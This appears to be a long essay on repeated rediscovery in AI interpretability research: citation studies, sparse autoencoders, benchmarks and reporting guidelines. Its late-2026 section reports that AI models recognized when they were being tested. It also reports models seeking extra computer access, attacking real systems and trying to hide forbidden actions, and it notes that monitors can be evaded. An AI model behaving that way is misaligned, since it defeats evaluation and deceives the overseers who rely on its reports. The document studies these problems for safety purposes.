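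The largest recent count covers the fields as a whole. Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Research Evolve?*, collected papers from NLP conferences, vision conferences and NeurIPS, which stood for machine learning in general. They found 138,049 citations from one paper in the collection to another. For each pair of fields they divided the number of citations by the number they would expect if authors chose papers from the collection at random. A value of 1 means that a field gets exactly its share. For 2022–2024 they found:

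| Citing field | Cited field | Observed ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | Vision | 0.06 |
| Vision | NLP | 0.11 |
| Machine learning | NLP | 0.38 |
| Machine learning | Vision | 0.65 |
| Vision | Machine learning | 1.12 |

If 30% of the papers in the collection were about vision, authors who chose at random would give vision papers 30 of every 100 citations. A value of 0.06 means that NLP authors would give them fewer than two. Relative to each field's size, machine-learning papers also cited vision more than they cited NLP, which agrees with Saphra's searches.

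Much of this separation is harmless, because a paper on machine translation seldom needs to cite one on face recognition. The separation matters here if interpretability papers leave out work they could have used, but Muntakim and colleagues did not examine those papers separately. Their collection also excludes ICML, ICLR, BlackboxNLP and the forums, so it lacks most of the mechanistic community's work.

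In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues studied interpretability from within NLP. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, along with the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. Most citations of interpretability and analysis papers came from other areas of research. In 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability and analysis paper had a 57.1% chance of being cited more than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. They also surveyed 138 people in NLP, and 60% of those who did not work on interpretability said it gave them research ideas.

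NLP interpretability was therefore visible enough for outsiders to find. There was also contact in the other direction, since the influential works that Mosbach and colleagues discuss include Anthropic's 2021 article on transformer circuits. But they acknowledge that their starting set of papers leaves out BlackboxNLP, the machine-learning conferences, the forums and Anthropic's own site, so their citation network can't show how often the two language communities cited each other.

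Other studies suggest that some of the forgetting is unrelated to the division between communities. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Singh and colleagues use the term "citational amnesia" for the tendency not to cite enough good, relevant work that is more than a few years old. They point out that nobody can measure this directly, because only an expert can judge which older papers were good and relevant, so they measured the age of the papers that NLP researchers cite. Most were no more than five years old. Wahle and colleagues found in 2023 that NLP was also becoming more insular, and in *Citation Amnesia* (2024) they reported a shift towards citing more recent work.

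A preference for recent work could explain some omissions in this history. In 2023, the neuroimaging paper on classifier weights was ten years old and SPINE was almost six, so even an NLP researcher might have missed them. But that preference cannot explain why Nanda's guide left out the 2020 activation swaps, which were only two years old when the guide came out.

Nobody seems to have published a count of citations among the three interpretability communities. Anyone making one would have to include forum posts and blogs, which the usual databases mostly leave out, and decide which community each author belongs to. The claim that the communities ignored one another therefore rests on individual reference lists and the testimony of people involved.

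### How much repetition is normal

Researchers duplicate each other's work even in well-connected fields. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that scientific discoveries are usually made by several people independently. He added that many discoveries apparently made only once would also have been made by others, if those researchers had not abandoned their work on learning that someone had finished first.

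Some of the repetition in interpretability looks like ordinary simultaneous discovery. Two papers that tested methods on networks with random weights, one on language and one on saliency maps, appeared a month apart in 2018, so the researchers could hardly have learned of each other's results in time. Geiger and Vig arrived at activation swaps at about the same time. Both worked with language models and had ties to NLP, so a division between communities explains little of the overlap. Once researchers could change a network's activations at will, swapping them was an obvious next step.

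The communities' separation better explains a rediscovery when the earlier work was easy to find and had been out for years. In 2022, Chan and colleagues published causal scrubbing without discussing a method for the same purpose that Geiger and colleagues had published at NeurIPS a year earlier. But even a long delay does not prove that separation was the cause. Been Kim, for example, knew of the problem with classifier weights and still used them in TCAV.

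Merton's argument can explain why two groups invent the same method, but not why people who know about the earlier work make the mistakes it warned about. Bricken and colleagues, for example, cited SPINE but still used the kind of penalty that SPINE had warned about.

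## What the repeated work cost AI safety research

Reinventing a tool wastes some of the inventor's time, but forgetting a warning about a method can do more damage, because everyone who uses the method until the problem is rediscovered may get wrong results without noticing. The seven cases include both.

| Case | First statement | Reappearance | Years between | Credited? | What later work added | What got lost |
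|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron labels | Image networks, 2017 | Language networks, 2019 and 2023 | 2–6 | Yes, in 2019 | Tests that change or remove a neuron | Later, the 2021 warning that labels can depend on the texts |
| Activation maximization | Image networks, 2009 | Distill, 2017 | 8 | Yes | Clearer pictures, a catalogue of neurons | Little |
| Concepts as directions | Word vectors, 2013 | Steering, 2022–2023 | 9–10 | Partly | Chat models, concepts that matter for safety | Comparisons with older probes; in TCAV, the warning about classifier weights |
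| Neurons with several meanings | Distributed representations, 1986 | "Polysemantic", 2020; "superposition", 2022 | 34–36 | Barely in 2020, better in 2022 | Models of when features share neurons | The 2018 proof that data alone can't identify the factors behind them |
| Dictionary learning | Vision in the brain, 1996 | Language models, 2021–2023 | 25–27 | Mostly | Scale, tests on a working model | Warnings about the sparsity penalty |
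| Swapping activations | Language models, 2020 | "Activation patching", 2022 | 2 | Sometimes | Tests of single connections | A clear terminology |
| Random controls | Saliency maps and probes, 2018 | Sparse autoencoders, 2023–2026 | 5–8 | Partly | Controls that randomize part of the autoencoder | The finding that random networks preserve word identity |

The number of years between the earlier and later work is a poor predictor of the harm. The term "polysemantic" came 34 years after "distributed representation" and made older papers harder to find, but it didn't cause any wrong experimental results. TCAV came only four years after the neuroimaging paper on classifier weights, and its users could get the sign of a concept's effect wrong.

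In most cases the later authors credited the earlier tool at least partly, and improved it. They were worse at picking up earlier warnings, because researchers look for a tool when they need one but don't search for warnings about problems they don't know they have. Reinventing a tool also does less harm, since the new one works as well as the original, whereas researchers usually relearn a warning only after the problem has misled someone.

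### Duplicated labour

The clearest example of duplicated work is on shrinkage, for which statisticians already had remedies. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists two reports of shrinkage in sparse autoencoders (SAEs) from 2024, and four works from the same year that tried to fix this or similar problems. A team that knew the statistics could have started with a fix, but would still have had to build it into an SAE and test it on a language model, which was probably most of the work. Knowing the statistics would mainly have saved the few months between the first SAE papers in autumn 2023 and the first reports of shrinkage.

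Duplication also creates work for whoever has to reconcile the results. Jenner and colleagues wrote a long comparison of causal scrubbing and causal abstraction because two groups had separately developed similar tests. Geiger and colleagues later had to sort out what people meant by "activation patching". Nobody has counted the hours spent on this work, but these examples are only a few papers, a small part of the field's output.

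### Late baselines and controls

Neel Nanda and seven colleagues described this loss from their own experience in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025. They had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thought they had made "significant tactical errors". They had judged SAEs by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity, and had found designs that did better. But they could not say what a smaller error meant, or how small it had to be for an SAE to be useful.

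Some researchers learned far more about sparse autoencoders when they applied them to specific tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. They believe they would have progressed much faster if they had used such tasks to measure their progress from the start.

The missing tests were not expensive. A researcher who worked on AxBench, the benchmark on which simple methods beat SAEs, says the team built it in a few months on a very small budget. The benchmark appeared in 2025, more than a year after the first SAE papers on language models.

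The separation between communities explains only part of this delay. The Google DeepMind team knew what a linear probe was, but it wasn't in the habit of asking whether a new method did a job better than an old one, and reading more papers would not necessarily have changed that.

### Concentration on one method

The same AxBench researcher dates the field's fixation on SAEs to the ten months from 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025. During that time, people used "mech-interp" to mean SAEs, which the researcher compares to using "carpentry" to mean hammers. Some junior researchers thought no other approach was conceivable. In August 2024, the researcher had warned publicly that SAEs had no record of successes to justify the rush. According to this account, few people took most negative results seriously until influential SAE researchers began to report their own, and then opinion turned too far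 against SAEs.

This source has a stake in the question, having worked on competing causal methods. But Google DeepMind's team, which had worked on SAEs, also concluded that they did not seem useful enough to justify the field's investment.

The AxBench researcher also estimated what it would cost to train the Gemma Scope SAEs again:

1. Google DeepMind reported that the project used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3. This gives 0.2 × 3.14 × 10²³, or about 6.3 × 10²² operations.
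2. A suitable chip can perform 2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At half that speed, which is typical, the job takes 6.3 × 10⁸ seconds on one chip, or about 175,000 hours.
3. At $1.20 to $2.00 per hour, the bill is $210,000 to $350,000.

The estimate leaves out the cost of running the Gemma models to produce the activations and storing about 20 pebibytes of them (a pebibyte is roughly a million gigabytes). It is also based on 16-bit arithmetic, although the researcher believes the project used slower 32-bit arithmetic. If the chips ran half as fast, the estimate would double to between $420,000 and $700,000.

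Few university groups could afford this for one experiment. But it is little compared with the tens of millions of dollars that went into the field after 2023, according to the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, which gives no breakdown. The main loss from concentrating on SAEs was therefore probably researchers' time. The money for Gemma Scope was not wasted either, because AxBench used its SAEs to show what was wrong with the method.

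Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, review five lines of work, from feature visualization to SAEs, and argue that each produced excitement followed by disappointment. In one of their examples, a 2023 DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, that handled a single task. When the task's format changed slightly, those parts explained less of the model's behaviour. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" and that the field should get fewer resources.

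Their alternative is representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. It also uses an old idea, concept vectors. In AxBench, plain prompting beat every steering method tested. In their history, they date feature visualization to 2015, six years after Erhan and colleagues introduced it. They also dismiss saliency maps in general for failing the test with random weights, although the plain gradient passed it.

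We can't know what researchers would otherwise have done with those ten months. They had plenty of alternatives, including probes, differences of means and activation swaps, and people who had learned the field from its older literature would have known about them.

### Misplaced confidence among outsiders

On 21 May 2024 Templeton and colleagues published their paper on SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet. Stephen Casper, who had objected to the community's new names in 2023, had made ten predictions about the paper two weeks earlier. On the day it was published, he judged in *EIS XIII* (Casper, 2024) that three had come true. If he had given a prediction probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points for fulfilling it and lost p points otherwise. His probabilities added up to about 3.74, the number of successes he expected, so the paper's three successes gave it a total of −0.74.

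Casper's more serious criticism was about how Anthropic presented its research. He complained that the company kept showing striking, hand-picked examples without testing whether SAEs beat other methods at any practical task. The paper also left out earlier work on misleading interpretations, such as the BERT study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, and Anthropic did not submit such papers to peer review. Casper was starting to wonder whether "safety washing", using safety research to win favourable publicity, explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

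The main evidence of harm was a claim by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In letters to the British Parliament and President Biden, the firm said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Casper thought Anthropic's publicity had contributed to this belief.

Several readers considered this unfair. They pointed out that Chris Olah had told the *New York Times* that many challenges remained, and that the paper included doubts about whether its measures captured what mattered. One wrote that the investors were lying, not misled. A commenter added that John Carmack, who had signed the letter to Biden, claimed not to have proofread it and later admitted the statement was false. Casper accepted most of these points, but still thought broad claims such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" helped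 spread the misconception.

Other replies concerned the science. One reader defended the paper because researchers needed to know whether SAEs worked on large models, and outsiders could not run that experiment. Another found that a feature for the danger of uncontrollable AI activated only weakly on some texts clearly about that danger. An alarm set to go off only at high activations would miss such texts, so the reader thought a monitor might have to react to any activation above zero.

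The letters show that influential people were willing to tell governments that interpretability had been solved, but not that Anthropic caused this. The 2024 paper cannot have caused it, because Casper cited the claim on the day the paper appeared. If Anthropic's publicity contributed, it was the publicity for earlier work. The thread contains no direct evidence of the team's motives, so the accusation of safety washing remains a suspicion. The complaint about missing comparisons is much better supported, because AxBench and Google DeepMind's own tests later showed how much such comparisons mattered.

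In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, drew attention with a 26,000-word post about the image network whose neuron responds to both cats and cars. He argued that the neuron detects a V shape common to both, and that tangled networks may be easier to understand than researchers had thought. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), one researcher called the post a major moment in scientific history. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the post gave the public an unrealistic picture.

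Experts can become overconfident too. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no circuit for deception, though one could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such reports state how much of the model the team examined and with what tools.

### Why the cost may have been small

One argument is that only new and well-funded teams could have answered some of the questions. In 2023 nobody knew whether SAEs would work on a state-of-the-art model, and Templeton and colleagues describe this as a major concern. Reading about word vectors or the visual cortex could not have settled it.

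The separate community also attracted people and money that the older fields might not have, and the money is still coming. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire after OpenAI's own AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. We can't tell how many newcomers would have joined if they had first had to read ten years of papers on probes.

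Repetition can also confirm a result. For example, Marks and Tegmark's warning about classifier weights agrees with the one from neuroimaging, which they apparently did not know about. A result that two groups reach separately is less likely to be an accident of one group's data or habits, but this helps only if someone notices the match.

Finally, older methods on small models might not have answered the safety questions anyway. SPINE worked on word vectors, which don't act, so it could not have revealed whether a model was deceiving its users. According to Google DeepMind, researchers had long predicted that models would behave differently when they recognized a test, but saw only minor signs of this before 2025. So nobody could have tested a remedy on a real case before then.

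These are good reasons to build new tools and try them on large models, but not to leave out old warnings, most of which apply to models of any size. A company able to train an SAE with 34 million features could also have compared it with a difference of means.

### What the old controls would have changed in 2023

If Cunningham and colleagues had known about the control experiments of 2018 and 2019 when they trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, they could have followed Adebayo and colleagues by giving the model random weights and repeating their analysis. Each SAE took less than an hour to train on one GPU, so training SAEs on one layer of 20 random copies of the model would have taken less than a day. Having GPT-4 describe the features would have added to the cost.

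The trained model would probably have scored better than the random one, since Heap and colleagues later found that the scores for trained and random versions overlapped only in a much larger model. The control was therefore easiest to run on small models, where SAEs would have passed it, and passing might even have given researchers too much confidence in the same scores for larger models.

The lesson from language research would have been more useful. Zhang and Bowman, using untrained networks, and Hewitt and Liang, using random tags, had shown that a probe can succeed just by recognizing words. An SAE team that knew this could have checked how well the current token alone predicted each feature's activation. For example, a feature labelled "French cities" might be active on 100 tokens, 90 of which are "Paris". The label may get a good score, but "the word Paris" describes the feature nearly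 as well, so the score is poor evidence that the model has grouped the cities together. This check needs no random network or extra training, and it works for models of any size.

The team could also have frozen the SAE's directions at random values, as Korznikov and colleagues did in 2026. This would have shown early which scores depended on what the SAE had learned.

Such checks would probably have changed researchers' measures of success more than their enthusiasm. After Heap and colleagues published their result, a forum user asked, in *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, how seriously to take it. One commenter replied that the result was valid but partly due to the automatic labelling, and was not surprised that SAEs learn features of the data rather than of the model. Google DeepMind's team changed course mainly because SAEs did badly at practical tasks. A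 team using the old controls in 2023 could have discredited the automatic scores at least a year earlier, but Anthropic and Google DeepMind would probably still have trained large SAEs to see what they could do.

### Interpretability as a safety tool in late 2026

In a December 2025 post, Google DeepMind's team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chooses a safety problem, finds a task on a current model that measures progress, and tries simple methods before complicated ones. The team thanks Casper, Been Kim and others for making these points earlier.

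The post's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved 0% of the time on the company's existing tests, largely because it was good at recognizing tests. Jack Lindsey's team computed a direction for this recognition from one pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. SAEs did no better than this simple vector, which is much like the "Love" minus "Hate" vector of 2023. The vector might also have contained something that caused misbehaviour directly, though Google DeepMind's team doubts this.

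One commenter objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their discoveries would be good for. The team agrees that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to understand networks completely but now gives more weight to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems than earlier Claude models without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Another is that investigators want to know what led AI systems to attack real computer systems and try to cover up forbidden actions.

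In Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, a linear probe indicated that the model recognized it was in a test 8–17% of the time, according to Astral Codex Ten. The researchers also used an SAE to study cases in which the model tried to give itself more access to a computer, and found active features for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these features made the model more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognize actions it should avoid. Someone who relied only on the features' labels, which were accurate, might have suppressed them and made the model less safe.

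SAEs therefore remain in use, mostly for exploration. In June 2026 Anthropic researchers called them "a valuable tool for characterizing important safety behaviors". The researchers typically start with a transcript of worrying behaviour and look for the features active in it.

Barez and colleagues, writing in November 2026, see interpretability as one safety measure among several. For finding hidden faults during evaluation, they recommend tests of behaviour, probes and automated audits by language models. For monitoring a model in use, they also list SAEs and circuits. But they warn that steering vectors and monitors can fail silently when inputs change, and that people who know how a monitor works may find ways to evade it. They also cite a 2026 study in which AI agents that audit other models gained no clear advantage from current tools for reading activations. Such tools could become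 more useful if models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, because agents that rely on a model's text would then have less information.

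## Ways to carry methods and lessons between fields

Surveys, workshops and better searches can help researchers discover earlier work. Benchmarks and reporting guidelines can get them to compare a new method with an old one even if they haven't read the older papers. Researchers have tried most of these remedies, but there is much evidence only about whether benchmarks work, and some of it is discouraging.

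### Surveys by mixed groups of authors

Surveys help newcomers who don't know which terms to look up. *Toward Transparent AI*, a 2022 survey by Räuker, Casper and others, sorted methods by the part of the network they explain, so a reader interested in neurons would find research on images and language side by side. But Casper was still listing rediscoveries in 2023, and the SAE papers of that autumn missed several lessons already in print.

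*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has nearly 30 authors drawn from several communities, including Martin Wattenberg of the TCAV team, David Bau, Atticus Geiger, Neel Nanda, Jessica Rumbelow and Casper. Its discussion of single neurons cites the 2009 paper on activation maximization and work by Dalvi and colleagues on language networks alongside the Circuits articles. It also mentions that neuroscientists had found brain cells that respond to several unrelated things. A newcomer who starts with this review will find much of the literature that popular introductions leave out.

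A good reference list in a review shows only which earlier work its authors knew about. To find out whether the review changes research, someone would have to check whether papers that cite it also run the older baselines.

### Workshops

A 2023 panel at BlackboxNLP brought together the two communities studying language models. ICML hosted a workshop on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. NeurIPS hosted another in 2025, and CVPR held one for vision models the same year.

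The history of one method suggests that this kind of contact can work. In a 2023 blog post, Nanda described attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effects of many activation swaps. Syed, Rager and Conmy applied it to the connections between a model's components and published the result at BlackboxNLP in 2024. The same year Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, who work on language, presented a more accurate version at the ICML workshop. Their version, EAP-IG, uses integrated gradients, a technique behind some saliency maps, and is one of the two methods that Li and Subramani later used to find circuits. It combines ideas from all three communities, and each of the two teams published at a venue associated with the other's community. The teams might have read each other's work without the workshops.

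Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe a more practical kind of meeting, where they invited teams to compete on a public benchmark of mechanistic methods. Four teams entered ten methods in total, a small turnout for a field of this size, although the leaderboard remains open.

### Benchmarks for causes inside a model

A benchmark addresses missing baselines, because the older methods already have scores on it. The idea was familiar in computer vision. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes network dissection as probably the first framework for comparing how interpretable different networks are, but points out that a neuron can match a labelled concept without being easy for people to understand.

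The shared task used a benchmark by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*. One part of it tests methods for finding circuits. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should prefer "Mary" to "John". The researchers give everything outside the circuit its activations from a different prompt and measure how much of this preference survives:

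f = (preference with the circuit − preference with no circuit) / (preference of the full model − preference with no circuit).

If the three preferences are 3, 0 and 4, then f is 3/4. They repeat this for circuits of many sizes and compute the area between f and 1, so the best possible score is 0. On this task, random circuits in GPT-2 scored 0.75, EAP-IG scored 0.03 and the best entries in the shared task scored 0.02. That left little room for improvement on this model, though harder tasks left more.

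The other part uses activation swaps to test whether a method can find where a model stores a variable, such as a city's continent. The table gives the percentage of swaps in Llama 3.1 8B that changed the answer as predicted, averaged over layers. The last two rows are entries in the shared task.

| What the researchers swap | Continent of a city | Position of the right answer in a quiz | Carrying the one in addition |
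|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected coordinates | 68 | 66 | 47 |
| Selected principal components | 62 | 53 | 37 |
| Selected SAE features | 64 | 58 | 38 |
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 77 | 54 |
| The same, with a simple nonlinear function | 84 | – | 53 |
| The same, with an added neural network | 83 | 81 | – |

SAE features did no better than the plain coordinates of the vector that passes between layers. The lack of this comparison delayed the field in 2024, and any new method can now be compared with the same baselines.

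The last two rows also show that a method can score well on a benchmark while repeating an old mistake. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible nonlinear method may find a variable that the model doesn't have, which "echoes" the memorization problem that language researchers had studied in probes. They say the method needs further controls before anyone can conclude that the model uses what the method finds. The benchmark doesn't require those controls, so a method can rank highly without them.

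### Benchmarks for sparse autoencoders

SAE researchers had mostly judged a design by how well it reconstructed activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that an infinitely large SAE could do this perfectly with one feature active at a time, by reserving a direction for each activation vector, but researchers would learn nothing from it.

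SAEBench scored more than 200 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) of seven designs on eight measures, including how well a few features detect a concept and whether changing one fact about a city leaves other facts unchanged. Better reconstruction did not reliably improve the other scores. Researchers judging by reconstruction alone would have rejected "Matryoshka" SAEs, whose smaller dictionaries are nested inside larger ones, because they rebuilt activations slightly less well than rival designs. Yet these SAEs were the best at separating concepts.

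More than a year later, Chanin, one of the benchmark's authors, tested its measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), first by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. On one version of a measure called targeted probe perturbation, the scores averaged 0.094, with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two SAEs tested once each would have to differ by about 3.93 × 0.021, or 0.083, before the difference meant much. Scores of 0.06 and 0.14 would therefore not show which SAE was better, even though one is more than twice the other.

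Chanin then tracked SAEs through training. When researchers removed 500 features at a time, scores on two of the measures fell as training went on, so these measures would give higher scores to an SAE that had hardly learned anything. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, one of the two also gave lower scores to SAEs that had recovered the features better, at similar settings. Chanin advises against using either measure.

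The remaining measures could distinguish very different SAEs but were less reliable at distinguishing similar ones, which are what researchers usually compare. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished four variants of one design, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other scores, the best-scoring variant was different for each of three training seeds. The most reliable measure of quality was a form of probing that Kantamneni and colleagues had developed. It uses 113 data sets, compared with five in the original benchmark.

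### Can benchmarks harm a young field?

In March 2024, a year before SAEBench, Olah and Jermyn warned against relying on such numbers too early in *Reflections on Qualitative Research*. They argue that one well-understood measurement can settle a question in an established science, where researchers know which hypotheses they are choosing between. Interpretability researchers don't yet know which hypotheses to consider, and a single number hides most of what might suggest new ones. They cite Anscombe's quartet, four data sets that have the same averages, spreads and correlation but look completely different when plotted. They also describe a change to their own dictionary learning method that looked promising on summary statistics. They discovered their mistake only when they looked at the features.

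For early research, they prefer what they call the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the measuring instrument. Robert Hooke, for example, did not need error bars to show that he had seen cells under a microscope. They add that the pattern must not come from some other source. A saliency map can look highly structured just because the photograph is, and much of the apparent meaning of the SAE features that Heap and colleagues found in random networks came from the text.

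A researcher who worked on AxBench replies that a field without benchmarks follows fashion. Popular groups get attention whatever they do, and everyone else has to keep justifying their assumptions. People are more likely to listen to an unfamiliar idea if it does well on a benchmark. The researcher shares the worry that benchmarks can make people refine old ideas when they should be trying new ones, but adds that a benchmark can be cheap and that a company like Anthropic could afford to make a new one every week.

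Recent research supports both arguments. Jørgensen and Hansen, of the Technical University of Denmark, challenged the AxBench result using AxBench itself. Chanin's audit showed that researchers had relied on two bad measures for more than a year, but Chanin could discover this because the measures were public and anyone could rerun them. When a team misjudges features by eye, outsiders have much less to check. That is a good reason to keep benchmarks, provided researchers test the measures and replace the ones that fail.

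### Shared mathematics, terms and software

If two methods are the same calculation, researchers can transfer results from one to the other without repeating the experiments. Geiger and colleagues did this for activation swaps, and Fel and colleagues for concept extraction. Kůr and colleagues proved a result that applies to a whole family of methods. Suppose a method rebuilds a layer's activations from a set of concepts with a typical error of r, and a change in the activations can change the output by at most L times as much. Replacing the activations with the rebuilt ones then causes a typical error in the output of at most L × r. With r = 0.1 and L = 5, this limit is 0.5.

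The same bound covers the factorization methods of computer vision and the SAEs of language research, so it only has to be proved once. In a deep network, however, L may be so large that the bound is useless. Tang and colleagues also used artificial data to show that a small error does not mean the method has found the right concepts.

Shared terms would help people find such connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) suggests borrowing philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation and its content. For a "Golden Gate Bridge feature", the vehicle is a direction in the activations and the content is the bridge. If one paper uses "feature" for the vehicle and another uses it for the content, their claims may seem to conflict when they address different questions.

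Attempts to unify methods can also introduce new terms. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, combine saliency maps, concepts and circuits in one framework for vision models. Their basic unit, the "pointwise feature vector", is the activation vector at one position in an image. They point out that in a transformer this is the vector for one token. The framework may well be useful, but a language researcher who searched for "activation vector" could easily miss it.

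Software can carry a method between fields even if researchers in those fields don't agree on terms. Prisma, which Sonia Joseph and colleagues released in 2025, gives vision researchers tools like those that had helped language researchers study transformers. It works with more than 75 image and video models and includes over 80 trained SAEs. Its developers found that good SAEs for images can need many more active features than those for text, so someone who copied the settings from language models might have concluded that SAEs don't work on images.

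### Guidelines for experiments

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts from two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that each was partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers can attach replications, failed attempts and criticisms to a paper at any time, and where the most useful checks gradually become guidelines.

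Lan and colleagues turn several old warnings into instructions, asking researchers to run a method on random networks or shuffled labels, as the saliency researchers did in 2018, and to follow a successful probe with an intervention. Their proposal is partly modeled on MIAME, a 2001 standard that lists what biologists must report about a microarray experiment so that others can interpret and repeat it. They want only minimal requirements, because a study that passes a checklist can still be wrong. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and its main examples cover how to run an experiment but not how to check whether someone has already run it.

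Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, explain why a guideline should require new kinds of data. A translation model might be trained on texts in which all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors. A neuron that makes the Spanish translation masculine could then be responding to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would be ordinary grammar. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs sentences about male teachers or female doctors.

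Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, think researchers should spend less effort on new methods and more on definitions and tests. They examined 617 papers on explaining models, published at three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 77% proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a study with users. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. About 53% had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it.

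One objection is that deep learning advanced through trial and error long before it had much theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that steadily improving predictions gave deep learning a clear sign of progress, which explanation methods lack. They mainly criticize methods that promise to help users, and they exempt research that studies a model's internals for scientific reasons. Much of the work in this history falls partly under that exemption, but its comparisons also lacked agreed tests.

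### Literature searches with AI

Language models should help most with finding older papers that use different words, which a keyword search misses. In an encouraging example from mathematics, Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney used thousands of GPT-5 queries in October 2025 to look into problems by Paul Erdős that a reference website listed as open, and found published solutions to ten. An OpenAI executive announced this as though the model had solved the problems, but the site's owner, Thomas Bloom, explained that "open" only meant he knew of no solution, so the model had found papers that an expert had missed. The count of ten doesn't measure how many published solutions the search missed.

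The survey of 617 papers gives a rough measure of how well a model can read a literature. Moshkovitz and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, then checked 25 randomly chosen answers by hand and agreed with 22 (88%). The sample is small, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. They selected the papers by searching abstracts for words such as "interpretability" and "explainable", which would have missed any paper on "probing" or "disentanglement" that used none of these words. Letting the model search before filtering by keyword could help find rediscoveries that such a filter would miss.

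Models could also produce false matches, as people have with the two meanings of "k-sparse", so a researcher should compare the equations before accepting that two methods are the same.

The seven cases in this history could be used to test whether a search tool can find the earlier work from a plain description of each later method, with the method's name left out. The test would be too easy for recent models, though, because critics have written about many of these cases online and the models may have learned the answers in training. Using new methods and having experts judge the results would be fairer.

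### A checklist applied to one method

The shared-task method that adds a neural network to distributed alignment search can show how a short check might work in practice.

1. **Describe it without its name.** The method trains a flexible function to pick out part of an activation vector, so that swapping this part between two inputs changes the model's answer as an algorithm predicts.
2. **Search three fields for the operation.** In language research, training a flexible function on activations leads to probes, and to Hewitt and Liang's finding that large probes can memorize random tags. In computer vision, asking whether a result depends on training leads to the 2018 tests with random weights. In neuroimaging, searching many places for an effect leads to the dead salmon and to corrections for multiple tests.
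3. **Run the oldest baseline and the controls.** Swapping the whole vector, which researchers have done since 2020, works for 53% of the continent swaps, compared with 83% for the new method. The version without the added network reaches 84%, so the network contributes nothing on this task. As a control, the researchers could assign each city a random continent and train the method to produce those answers. If it did nearly as well, the 83% would say little about what the model knows.
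4. **Report the search.** A paper could do this in three sentences: "We searched the ACL Anthology, the CVPR proceedings and the Alignment Forum for methods that swap or decode part of an activation vector. The closest is distributed alignment search, which our method extends. Work on probes suggests that ours could memorize its training examples, so we also report its score on random labels."
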